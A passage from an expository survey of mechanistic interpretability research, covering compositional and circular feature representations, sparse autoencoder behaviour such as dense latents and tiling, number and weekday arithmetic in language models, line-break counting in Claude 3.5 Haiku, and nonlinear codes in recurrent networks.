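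Splitting concepts into parts reduces the number of directions but increases the number active at once, and the dimensions needed for linear reading depend much more on the second. In the formula of Garg and colleagues, they grow with *k*² log *n*, for *k* active features out of *n*. Going from 900 whole objects to 60 parts lowers the logarithm from 6.8 to 4.1, but going from one active feature to two raises *k*² from 1 to 4. Ignoring constants, the total rises from about 7 to about 16. So if a network can use superposition freely, composition does not minimise the dimensions needed, and its main advantage is generalisation.

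### Do transformers find the parts?

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on data built from known parts. Five hidden random processes ran in parallel, and each emitted one of three or four symbols at every step. Each combination of five symbols had its own token, for 432 tokens in all. The transformers received only these tokens, with nothing to indicate that each one combined five symbols.

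To predict the next token, the network has to track what the earlier tokens reveal about each process. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state, and normalising it removes one dimension. Tracking the five processes separately therefore takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas a joint code would have needed 135. The five processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces, and this separation was already present in the token vectors before any layer had acted on them. Networks with 480 dimensions, which had ample room for the joint code, gave similar results.

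Shai and colleagues then made factoring lose information by replacing some tokens at random, so that an observer could never be sure whether a token was genuine. That uncertainty links the five processes, and a code that tracks them separately loses information about the links. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded into more dimensions as it became worthwhile to recover the lost information.

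The researchers interpret this as a built-in bias towards factoring. The network could also be learning the separate processes first, if they account for most of what there is to learn and the links between them are a refinement. The experiment's data had clean, independent parts, and natural text may not divide so neatly.

### Parts or whole objects in the dictionary

Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular vectors of length 1. It represents a red square, with both parts at strength 1, as the vector red + square.

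A sparse autoencoder with six latents, one for each part, rebuilds this vector from two latents with a total activation of 2. An autoencoder with nine latents can give each object its own direction, such as (red + square)/√2, and then needs only one latent, with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the activity penalty favours the nine whole objects, as it favoured the diagonal in the earlier two-dimensional example.

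Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tried a smaller version, with two pairs of features in two dimensions. Their autoencoders mostly learned the diagonal directions, which represent combinations of features. In the first experiment, the two active features always had equal strength. A commenter objected that all the data therefore lay on the diagonals, so the combinations were arguably the real features of that dataset, and Anders agreed.

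In the second experiment the strengths varied independently, and the autoencoders found the combinations even more cleanly. The penalty is still slightly lower for the combinations. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, total activation averages about 0.94 with the combinations and 1 with the parts.

Anders and colleagues also tried inputs that contained a single feature 75% of the time. The autoencoders found the parts more often, but not reliably. By the same arithmetic, the parts have the lower average, about 0.63 against 0.77, so these failures probably came from training getting stuck rather than from the objective. The researchers expected larger sets of features to favour the parts, because each combination would be rarer.

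Sparsity can also favour a dictionary of parts over one of pairs. Suppose there are two families of nine parts each, with three parts active in each family at a time. A dictionary of parts has 18 entries, of which six are active. A dictionary of pairs has 81 entries, of which nine are active, because each active part in one family pairs with all three in the other. An autoencoder that minimises the number of active latents should therefore learn the parts. But the usual penalty adds up activations instead of counting latents, and this can still favour the pairs. If all the parts are perpendicular and have strength 1, the nine pairs have a total activation of only 4.24, compared with 6 for the parts.

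So which dictionary is sparser depends on how many features are active and how we measure sparsity. Both are unrelated to which code the network uses, since its later layers might need the 81 pairs regardless of how many are active.

If a network gave all nine coloured shapes unrelated directions, six part directions could not rebuild them, so the geometry would rule out a description in terms of parts. But when the vectors are sums of part vectors, the activations are compatible with either nine features for the coloured shapes or six for their parts.

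### Neurons and directions in a human test

The directions in a dictionary usually involve many neurons, whether the dictionary lists parts or wholes. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find such directions easier to interpret than single neurons. They took 80 neurons from ResNet50, an image classifier. For each neuron, they collected the 300 images that activated it most, split its layer's activations on those images into ten non-negative directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

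Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or direction and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first set. Guessing would give a score of 50%. The researchers recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed the results of 393.

| Experiment | Directions | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Basic task | 83.5% | 78.8% |
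| With object categories matched across the two sets | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| With synthetic images added | 80.0% | 74.1% |

The matching in the second experiment was meant to keep people from using shortcuts, such as noticing that one set was full of monkeys. It only partly worked because suitable images were not always available. In all three experiments, the advantage of directions grew in deeper layers.

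Zeroing a direction's activation also lowered the classifier's score for the image more than zeroing a neuron's, except in the earliest block of layers. This comparison is somewhat uneven because a direction can carry activity from many neurons.

Colin and colleagues caution that people can see that a set of images belongs together without understanding what the network responds to in them. The experiment also shows people directions one at a time, so it doesn't test whether they can follow how several directions combine.

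### The binding problem

A compositional code becomes ambiguous when two objects appear together. A red square and a blue circle give the sum red + square + blue + circle, and so do a blue square and a red circle, so the sum doesn't determine which colour goes with which shape. This ambiguity is called the binding problem. The local code avoids it because the two scenes activate different neurons.

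In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), Wattenberg and Viégas survey ways a network could keep the pairing and ask how each would affect a search for feature vectors. They call their arguments conjectural.

**Matrices.** A network can leave one object's vector *x* unchanged and multiply the other's vector *y* by a fixed matrix A before adding them:

z = x + Ay

The two scenes now have different vectors, since A marks the parts of the second object. Attention heads do something similar when they pass information from another token through their weights. But an autoencoder trained on such vectors would probably find two directions for red, *v* and A*v*, and two for every other concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. If one matrix mapped many latents onto their duplicates, that would be good evidence for this mechanism, and researchers could use the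 matrix to shorten the catalogue of features.

Echo features could also mislead anyone trying to steer a model. Suppose one layer adds a copy of the previous token's vector, transformed by a matrix A, to each token's vector, and *v* is the direction for toxic content. A probe trained on a harmless final word might learn A*v*, the trace of a toxic word just before it. If later layers rely mainly on *v*, subtracting A*v* would do little to make the output less toxic. Several studies have found that the best direction for predicting a behaviour is not the best one for controlling it. Echo features could explain this, as could the difference between reading and writing vectors.

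**References between tokens.** A transformer can also keep the two objects in separate tokens and record which tokens belong together. It could add a pointer (a vector for the other token's position) or give both tokens a matching identifier. Wattenberg and Viégas cite work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found a subspace in which related tokens have similar vectors. These identifiers could differ from text to text, as long as unrelated tokens get clearly different ones. No direction in the subspace would then have a fixed meaning, so a dictionary or an ordinary probe might find nothing useful there.

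The information would lie in comparisons between tokens. The language model BERT provides a precedent, because the squared distance between two suitably transformed token vectors approximates how far apart the words are in the sentence's grammatical tree. Wattenberg and Viégas therefore suggest training dictionaries on differences between token vectors.

An older proposal is to multiply the parts together. The outer product of a colour vector and a shape vector is a table with one entry for each combination of their coordinates. If each of three colours and three shapes has its own coordinate, a red square becomes a 3 × 3 table with a single 1 in it. A scene with two objects is the sum of two such tables. This is the nine-unit local code again, so binding by multiplication brings back the whole-object features that composition was supposed to avoid.

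For vectors of length *n*, the table has n² entries, so most versions compress it back to length *n*. With *m* features there are still up to m² possible pairs. A dictionary might list the common pairs separately and miss the rare ones. In one small language model, an autoencoder found a latent for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general latent for English prepositions. Products could explain this pattern, but so could a tendency of autoencoders themselves to learn combinations. Direct evidence is mixed. A study of the image-and-text model CLIP found little sign of such binding, while work on recurrent networks found some.

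### Features that are active much of the time

Some parts are relevant to nearly every input. For example, each of the five processes in Shai and colleagues' experiment has a state at every token. Autoencoders trained on language models also contain latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, even though their training favors rare features. Some researchers saw these dense latents as a training fault and added penalties to remove them.

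*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested that view on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the activations of the model's last layer, then removed from those activations the subspace spanned by the dense latents, those active on more than 10% of tokens. A new autoencoder trained on what was left learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparser latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

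So the activations themselves contain something that produces dense latents. The test does not show that each latent is a meaningful unit.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Such a pair often seems to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. An autoencoder's latents cannot go below zero, so it needs one latent for the positive values and another for the negative values. In the toy model of superposition, by contrast, such a pair represented two features sharing a dimension.

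Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could identify into six classes.

| Class | What the latents track | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with distance stronger than 0.4 |
| Context-binding | The topic currently under discussion | Steering, in middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | 40% of dense latents in the last layer |
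| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | 20% of dense latents in the last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts activity with an AUC of about 0.8 (chance is 0.5) |
| PCA | The direction of greatest variance | One opposite pair closely matches it |

Some nullspace latents help set the model's confidence. Before producing its output, Gemma rescales the activation vector to a standard size. A large component in a direction that barely affects the choice of token therefore shrinks everything else, which makes the output less certain. Removing one pair of these latents lowered the output's entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held the rescaling fixed, which is consistent with this explanation.

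Context-binding latents are the hardest to fit into a catalogue of fixed meanings, because what they track seems to change from text to text. In one text, one latent in a pair seemed to track facts about a casino and the other the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two seemed to track healthcare and a press conference. The researchers steered the model towards each latent and used a second language model to classify which topic the resulting text resembled. For this pair, the second model failed to pick a topic in about 4% of cases when it was given examples from the same text, but in 71% when the examples came from other texts.

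One would expect this if the direction worked like a temporary label for whatever is being discussed. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that the direction has a constant meaning too abstract for people to recognise. These figures also come from one of the pairs that responded best to steering.

More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained. Some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Others may span the right subspace but point in the wrong directions within it. When several features are active on almost every token, many sets of directions can reconstruct their subspace equally well, and a sparsity penalty does little to steer an autoencoder toward the ones the network uses.

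## Features that need several dimensions

Some subspaces may have no single correct set of directions for a sparse autoencoder to find. On a clock face, the angle of the hour hand gives the hour, while its horizontal and vertical positions mean little separately. A network could use a plane in the same way. But any two directions span a plane, so researchers need a way to distinguish a feature that needs two dimensions from two unrelated features that appear together.

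### When a feature cannot be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a statistical test. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a point in a low-dimensional space to each input on which it is active. Over many inputs, these points form a cloud. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the cloud divides its coordinates into two groups, *a* and *b*, that meet at least one of two conditions:

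- *Separable:* *a* and *b* are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).
- *Mixture:* the cloud consists of two parts that don't overlap, and *b* is always zero in one of them. In symbols, p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), where *w* lies strictly between 0 and 1 and δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible.

Latitude and longitude are an example of the separable case. A model might represent each town's location as a point in a plane, but knowing a town's latitude helps little in predicting its longitude, so the plane holds two one-dimensional features that occur together. The independence is only approximate because land covers the globe unevenly. Dog breeds are an example of a mixture. If each breed has its own direction and a dog has only one breed, then only one coordinate is nonzero for any given dog,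 and the feature splits into one feature per breed.

A circle cannot be split in either way. Knowing a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to at most two values, so the coordinates are not independent, and they remain dependent however the circle is rotated. A straight line meets a circle at no more than two points, so no sizeable part of the cloud has b = 0. Weekdays exclude one another just as breeds do, but on a circle they share two dimensions, and neighbouring days have similar vectors.

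However, seven exact points are not a circle. If all days are equally common, a line through Monday and Tuesday contains two sevenths of the probability, which makes the seven points a mixture by the letter of the formula. Real activations scatter around such points, and Engels and colleagues replaced the strict conditions with two graded measures:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

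The separability index *S* is the smallest mutual information between *a* and *b* over all rotations. The mixture index *M* is the largest share of the points that lies in a narrow band around some line, with ε set to 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high *S* and a low *M*. Both measures describe the shape of the cloud of points and don't depend on how the network uses it.

Engels and colleagues then revised the superposition hypothesis to treat an activation vector as a sum of many sparse, irreducible features in nearly orthogonal subspaces. They prove that the number of such subspaces can still grow exponentially with the dimension of the activation space. But in the arrangement they construct, doubling the dimension of each feature cuts the exponent to a quarter, so a network would have room for more features if it kept each one low-dimensional.

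### Finding circles in a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder can help find these features even though each latent is a single direction. If it had only two latents for a circle, both would have to be active on nearly every point. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so a large autoencoder tends to learn many latents that point to different parts of the circle. Neighbouring latents have similar directions.

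Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their dictionary directions. For each group, they rebuilt the activations using only that group's latents, skipping inputs where none were active. They then projected the results onto pairs of principal components (the directions of greatest variance) and either inspected the plots or applied the two measures.

In GPT-2 small, the researchers divided about 25,000 latents into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups. Three contained circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000 on a score that combined the two measures. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they examined about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 groups and again found circles for the days and months. The Mistral plot of the months also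 had points for seasons, with "winter" between December and January.

They found no other obviously interpretable and irreducible features in Mistral and said they did not know why there were so few. Perhaps their clustering was too weak, the other features had more than two dimensions, they failed to recognise some of the high-scoring groups, or few such features exist.

### Arithmetic with days and months

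Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Combining seven days with seven durations gave 49 prompts, and twelve months with twelve durations gave 144.

| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

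GPT-2 scores close to chance, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic. The two larger models failed at the same sums when written in plain modular notation, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

The researchers then changed the starting day inside the two larger models. They trained a linear probe to map the first five principal components of the activations on the day's token to a circle, with day *k* at the angle 2πk/7. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the point on this circle to Thursday's position. They also set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all prompts, because other traces of Monday might have affected the answer.

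As baselines, they replaced the whole layer with activations from a prompt about the other day, replaced only its five main components, or replaced the whole layer with its average activations. They measured how far each change shifted the model's scores from the old answer to the new one. In early layers, editing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole layer, and usually better than replacing the five components. When they tried other points in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

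Editing the plane from the autoencoder also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, where the researchers had found the plane, the edit produced an average score difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a probe trained directly on that layer (more negative is better). At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the layer 8 probe had almost no effect.

So the circle contains enough information about the starting day for later layers to produce an answer, but this does not show how they do the arithmetic. They could rotate around the circle, or look up the day and use some other procedure.

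### Linear does not have to mean one-dimensional

These circles are counterexamples to the early version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature is one-dimensional. Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that his team's original wording had combined this claim with a separate one, that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning they add and scale.

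A circular feature can still add and scale. Let *u* and *v* be perpendicular directions of length 1. The activation vector could then be

r (cos θ · u + sin θ · v) + other features

where the angle θ gives the day and *r* gives the strength of the feature. Doubling *r* doubles the feature's contribution, and the other features still add on as before. This restricts the geometry, because changes of meaning have to be changes of angle, and the whole circle has to shrink to a single point as the feature fades. The GPT-2 circles seem to fit. Engels and colleagues found that their main component was an intensity that appeared as the radius of the circle, so that the full shape was more like a cone.

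Olah considers mathematical linearity the more important claim. If some features need several dimensions, most interpretability methods can adapt, but if features don't add and scale, researchers have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret weights. The success of probes and steering vectors supports mathematical linearity. Even when the days of the week lie on a circle, each day has its own direction that a probe can detect or a steering vector can add. Engels and colleagues agree with the distinction and use "linear" in their title to mean one-dimensional. A circular code need not be mathematically nonlinear, though some codes are.

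### Between Tuesday and Wednesday

If each day of the week has its own direction, one could describe the circle as seven related directions, without the curve. Olah thinks any multidimensional feature can probably be described in a similar way. He suggests that the curve is the more natural description if points between the known ones also have meaning. For example, a model might represent midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday.

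Engels and colleagues had similarly given Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday", which moved the activations slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday", which moved them slightly towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

That interpretation now looks doubtful. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, combined 22 clock times with the seven days and measured the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Early and late times shifted the points in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted them about as much. Almost all the variation due to clock time (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

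Gupta and colleagues also used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the model along the ring towards an adjacent day. The predicted hour hardly changed, but it moved by one or two hours when they steered the same distance along the part of the early-to-late shift that lies outside the ring.

They also moved the layer 2 activations around the ring at constant speed and recorded the effect later in the network. The output changed little near each day's position and rapidly between positions. In about 33,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, the activations again formed seven clusters, with few activations between them. Changing the preceding text shifted the whole arrangement without rotating it.

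Steering at layer 28, near the end of the network, did produce smoother changes. But late layers mostly prepare the output, so a gradual shift between two answers there doesn't show that the model represents a time halfway between two days.

The main results come from one model with eight billion parameters, although two others showed similar variations in sensitivity. In the main model at least, seven directions arranged in calendar order describe the weekdays about as well as a continuous ring would. These directions still lie in a shared plane, unlike seven unrelated directions.

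### Helices for numbers

A circle suits quantities that repeat. Whole numbers don't repeat, but their last digits do, and a code can combine both aspects by adding circles to a line. It represents the number *a* by

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

with a further cosine and sine for each additional period *T*. With one period, these coordinates trace a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a generalised form of this helix in three mid-sized language models. Their interventions showed that it strongly affects addition and subtraction, and that it also plays some part in multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic.

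They propose that the models add by rotating, a method that researchers call the Clock algorithm. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. The angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 4. This gives the last digit of 14. A network can calculate the new position from the old ones with identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

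The rough size of the answer has to come from the linear part or from longer periods. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes a similar split in earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, where MLP layers approximated the size of the answer with slow waves and attention layers used fast waves for the modular part. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), whether models trained on addition from scratch learn such waves depends on how the tokenizer divides up the numbers.

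According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B appears to find the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It does not rotate six places around its circle of months.

The strongest evidence comes from moving activations between prompts. Feucht and colleagues found the subspaces that held the answers at layer 18, then copied their contents from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months. The model tended to answer "February". When they copied in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a sum, it tended to answer 14. It also gave different numbers for month questions that summed to 3 and to 15, although both correspond to March, so it had not yet reduced the sum to a month. Copying in this direction worked in over 60% of examples, counting outputs that were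 100 too high (such as 114 for 14), and never made the model name a month.

The waves at this layer had periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 7 or 12. The researchers could use probes trained only on ordinary addition to steer answers about weekdays, months and hours, although they had to amplify the waves tenfold. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, did the adding for all the tasks.

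Feucht and colleagues still found a circle on the token for the starting day or month, and another for the answer at the end of the prompt from around layers 22 to 25. The model had begun to produce the answer by layer 18, before the second circle appeared. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, since editing the starting circle would change which number goes into the sum. It also shows that a representation's shape can be a poor indication of how the model calculates the answer, even when changing the representation changes the answer.

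### Counting characters in a line

In the clearest case of a model computing with a curve, the curve represents the length of a line of text. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a language model has to compute the length of the current line, the intended line width, and whether the next word will fit. It receives only tokens, with no indication of how many characters each contains.

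In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in wrapped text. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

#### How the model represents the count

The average activation vectors for counts of 1 to 150 characters so far in the line form a twisted curve rather than lying along a single direction, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe could still predict the count very accurately, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), because the curve advances steadily in one direction while bending in others. Similarly, height alone shows how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase.

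A curve in a few dimensions can represent 150 counts with vectors of similar lengths while keeping neighbouring counts distinct. A straight line would work poorly. If neighbouring counts were a fixed distance apart, the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and the model rescales its activation vectors between layers, which removes much of the information in their lengths. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

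The bending has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for counts even further apart are somewhat similar again. The researchers reproduced it by taking 150 points around a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and squeezing them into five dimensions as accurately as possible.

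#### How the model uses the count

To detect the end of a line, the model compares two curves, one for the current count and one for the line width. It does so with attention heads, which compare tokens by taking dot products of transformed vectors. If both quantities were numbers on a line, the dot product would be proportional to their multiple. A count of 42 in a 50-character line would give 2,100, and a count of 60 in a 100-character line would give 6,000, even though the second line has far more room left. On a circle, one can rotate the count first and get a score such as

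cos(φ(k − i − s))

where *i* is the count, *k* is the width, φ is the angle for one character and *s* is a fixed offset. Within one turn, this score is highest when exactly *s* characters remain, whatever the width.

The model's curves are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work in this way. In the residual stream, the probe directions for counts and widths had cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. After a head transformed them, the similarity reached nearly 1 for counts slightly below the width. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, because its output is similar for both. Several heads with different offsets can together determine how many characters remain.

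The model then has to compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word. Near the end of the network, it represents these two lengths in almost perpendicular subspaces. A straight boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't, so a later layer can tell them apart with a weighted sum. A boundary derived from average activations separated real line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91. Some of the errors arose because the model had predicted a different next word.

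#### Interventions and illusions

Removing the six-dimensional subspace that represents the character count greatly increased the model's errors where a line break came next, but had little effect elsewhere. The researchers also edited the count in an example whose last line had 42 characters out of a limit of 50. The expected next word, "aluminum", needed ten more, including a space and full stop. Replacing the average vector for 42 with the average for other counts changed whether the model predicted a line break, and changing only the six dimensions was enough to do this.

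Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers cause an error deliberately. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in files that record changes to computer code, they attend to the symbol "@@", which marks a place to start counting. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose, without changing the length of the line, diverted these heads from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings that the researchers tried had only moderate effects, and most of the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were also related to code or separators.

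These experiments are stronger evidence for a curve than the weekday experiments are. Ordinary text contains lines of every length, so the model's activations regularly fall on the points between any two distant counts, and the heads rely on the order and spacing of those points.

Before they found the curve, Gurnee and colleagues tried probing and patching alone and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the model kept the current count separate from the line width. The breakthrough came from a dictionary of ten million latents, trained with a crosscoder (a variant of the sparse autoencoder). Ten of these latents responded to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. Together they could rebuild the curve quite accurately, with slight kinks. The researchers regard the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of one object. They say that using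 only the latents adds a "complexity tax", because it breaks a simple rotation into many separate interactions.

### How a dictionary tiles a curve

The ten counting latents are an example of tiling, in which many latents each cover a small part of a curve. The usual sparsity penalty on total activation helps explain tiling. Suppose an autoencoder has four latents for a circle of radius 1, pointing right, up, left and down. A point at 45° needs two latents with activations of 0.71 each, a total of 1.41, and the average total over the whole circle is 1.27. If the autoencoder adds four diagonal latents, the point at 45° needs only one latent with an activation of 1. The total is now highest halfway between neighbouring latents, at 1.08, and the average falls to about 1.05. Both dictionaries can rebuild the circle perfectly, so the penalty favours the one with more latents.

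*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) compares tiling with "capture". An autoencoder captures a curve or surface if one group of latents can rebuild every point on it, and the group has no more latents than the number of dimensions the shape occupies (two for a circle).

They prove that capture follows if the dictionary contains *k* latents that exactly span the shape's *k*-dimensional subspace, reconstruction is good, and every pair of directions in the dictionary has a dot product smaller than 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. For a circle, this limit is one third. In the example with eight latents, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.71, so the theorem doesn't apply to a dictionary that has already tiled the circle. The proof also assumes an idealised method of choosing the active latents, which a trained encoder may not match.

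To see what happens in practice, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and examined how they represented colours, temperatures, ages, dates and other concepts that vary by degrees. For each concept's shape, they added latents one at a time and tracked how much of the variation the group could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupied, so the autoencoders had not captured the shapes compactly.

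The autoencoders' latents overlapped and partly duplicated one another rather than dividing the shapes into separate regions. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, some tracked the decade and others tracked the last digit, so they became active every ten years. Someone who looked at one of the last-digit latents by itself might see only an odd list of dates.

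The researchers also steered the model along these shapes by averaging the activations for successive ranges of a concept and moving in small steps from one average to the next. When they did this for temperature, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly and predictably. Increasing a single latent would push the activations off the curve, which may be one reason steering with individual latents is often unreliable. Bhalla and colleagues also saw smooth changes for days of the week, but the later work on weekdays suggests that smooth outputs alone do not show that the points in between are meaningful.

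If a dictionary has split a curve into many latents, researchers have to group those latents to recover the curve. Bhalla and colleagues argue that clustering them by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, can fail because latents that capture a shape may be perpendicular to one another, and latents that tile distant parts of it need not be similar either. This might partly explain why Engels and colleagues found so few multidimensional features.

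They instead fitted a statistical model of which latents are active together. The model gives each pair of latents a coupling, adjusted for how often each latent is active. Latents that jointly span a shape have positive couplings because they tend to be active together, and latents that cover separate parts of it have negative couplings because they tend not to be. In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings recovered the three groups, but similarity of direction did not. The test was small, and the researchers consider the method an unreliable workaround because latents that respond to several things disrupt the grouping. The method did find one shape they had not been looking for, which tracked the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

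Tiling may also explain why autoencoders trained on the same activations often learn different latents. A curve can be cut up in many ways, and none has to be better than the others. Bhalla and colleagues found only weak matches between the directions in different dictionaries. But when they compared the latents' activations on points from a single shape, they found that the arrangement of those points was very similar across dictionaries.

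## Information that no linear readout recovers

Features on circles and curves can still be linearly readable. Some other codes contain information that no weighted sum of the activations can recover, though a suitable nonlinear procedure can.

That description alone is too broad. The pixels of a photograph determine whether it shows a dog, but no linear readout of the pixels can recover that information. A decoder that detects the dog is doing the recognition itself, so it would be odd to say that the pixels represent dogs nonlinearly. Claiming that a network represents something nonlinearly also requires evidence that the network stores and uses it in that form.

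### Linear and nonlinear superposition

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a precise definition for features in superposition. They score a decoder on each feature *i* by the share of its variance that the decoder explains:

R² = 1 − E[(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²] / Var(fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the feature's true strength and f̂ᵢ is the decoder's estimate. A perfect decoder has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an R² of 0. A feature in superposition counts as recovered if a decoder reaches an R² of at least 1 − ε, for a chosen tolerance ε. The feature is in *linear superposition* if a linear decoder can reach that score, and in *nonlinear superposition* if only a nonlinear decoder can.

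Linear superposition is possible with more features than dimensions, provided the features are correlated. For example, if one feature always equals the sum of two others, two dimensions are enough to represent all three.

The antipodal pair from the toy model is an example of nonlinear superposition. It stores two features as h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. Shi and colleagues calculate that a ReLU decoder has an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 for p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder has an R² of exactly ½ for any *p*. A low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent.

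However, this code is only mildly nonlinear. A threshold at h = 0.5 detects the first feature correctly unless both features are active, which happens on 0.25% of inputs when p = 0.05. So a linear probe that only has to classify the feature as active or inactive would do very well here, though thresholds also fail on some other codes.

### Storing order as size

Suppose a network has to remember two tokens in order, and each is either A = (1, 0) or B = (0, 1). It could store them in a single vector as

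h = first + 0.1 × second

| Tokens | *h* | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) | A |
| AB | (1, 0.1) | B |
| BA | (0.1, 1) | A |
| BB | (0, 1.1) | B |

The four points lie on one line, in the order of the table. A threshold in the middle identifies the first token. But the second token alternates along the line, so a single threshold classifies it correctly for at most three of the four pairs. If the pairs are equally common, the best linear decoder has an R² of about 0.99 for the first token and 0.01 for the second.

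Recovering the second token takes two steps. For (1, 0.1), the larger coordinate shows that the first token is A. Subtracting A leaves (0, 0.1), which points towards B.

A sparse autoencoder with one latent for A and one for B would reconstruct all four vectors perfectly, but it could easily mislead a researcher. The latent for A has activations of 1.1 on AA, 1 on AB, 0.1 on BA and 0 on BB. Its strongest examples all begin with A, and the weak activation on BA looks like noise.

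Whether this code violates the linear representation hypothesis depends on the choice of features. If "A in second place" is a feature with the vector (0.1, 0), the activation vector is a sum of feature vectors, as the hypothesis requires. The code fails only the further criterion of linear readout, because the vector for "A in first place" points in the same direction and is ten times as long.

### Onion codes in recurrent networks

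Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code of this kind in trained gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU processes one token at a time and stores all the information it keeps in a single vector, the hidden state. Gates control how much each new token changes each coordinate of that vector.

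The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. Each token they produced became their next input. The smallest network, with 48 dimensions, repeated 95% of the sequences exactly, and networks with 128 or more repeated essentially all of them.

The researchers first guessed that each position had its own linear subspace. They searched for these subspaces, copied the contents of some from one sequence's hidden state into another's, and checked whether the network produced the expected mixture. This worked only in the largest networks. Subspaces that held pairs of neighbouring tokens explained the medium-sized networks but not the smallest.

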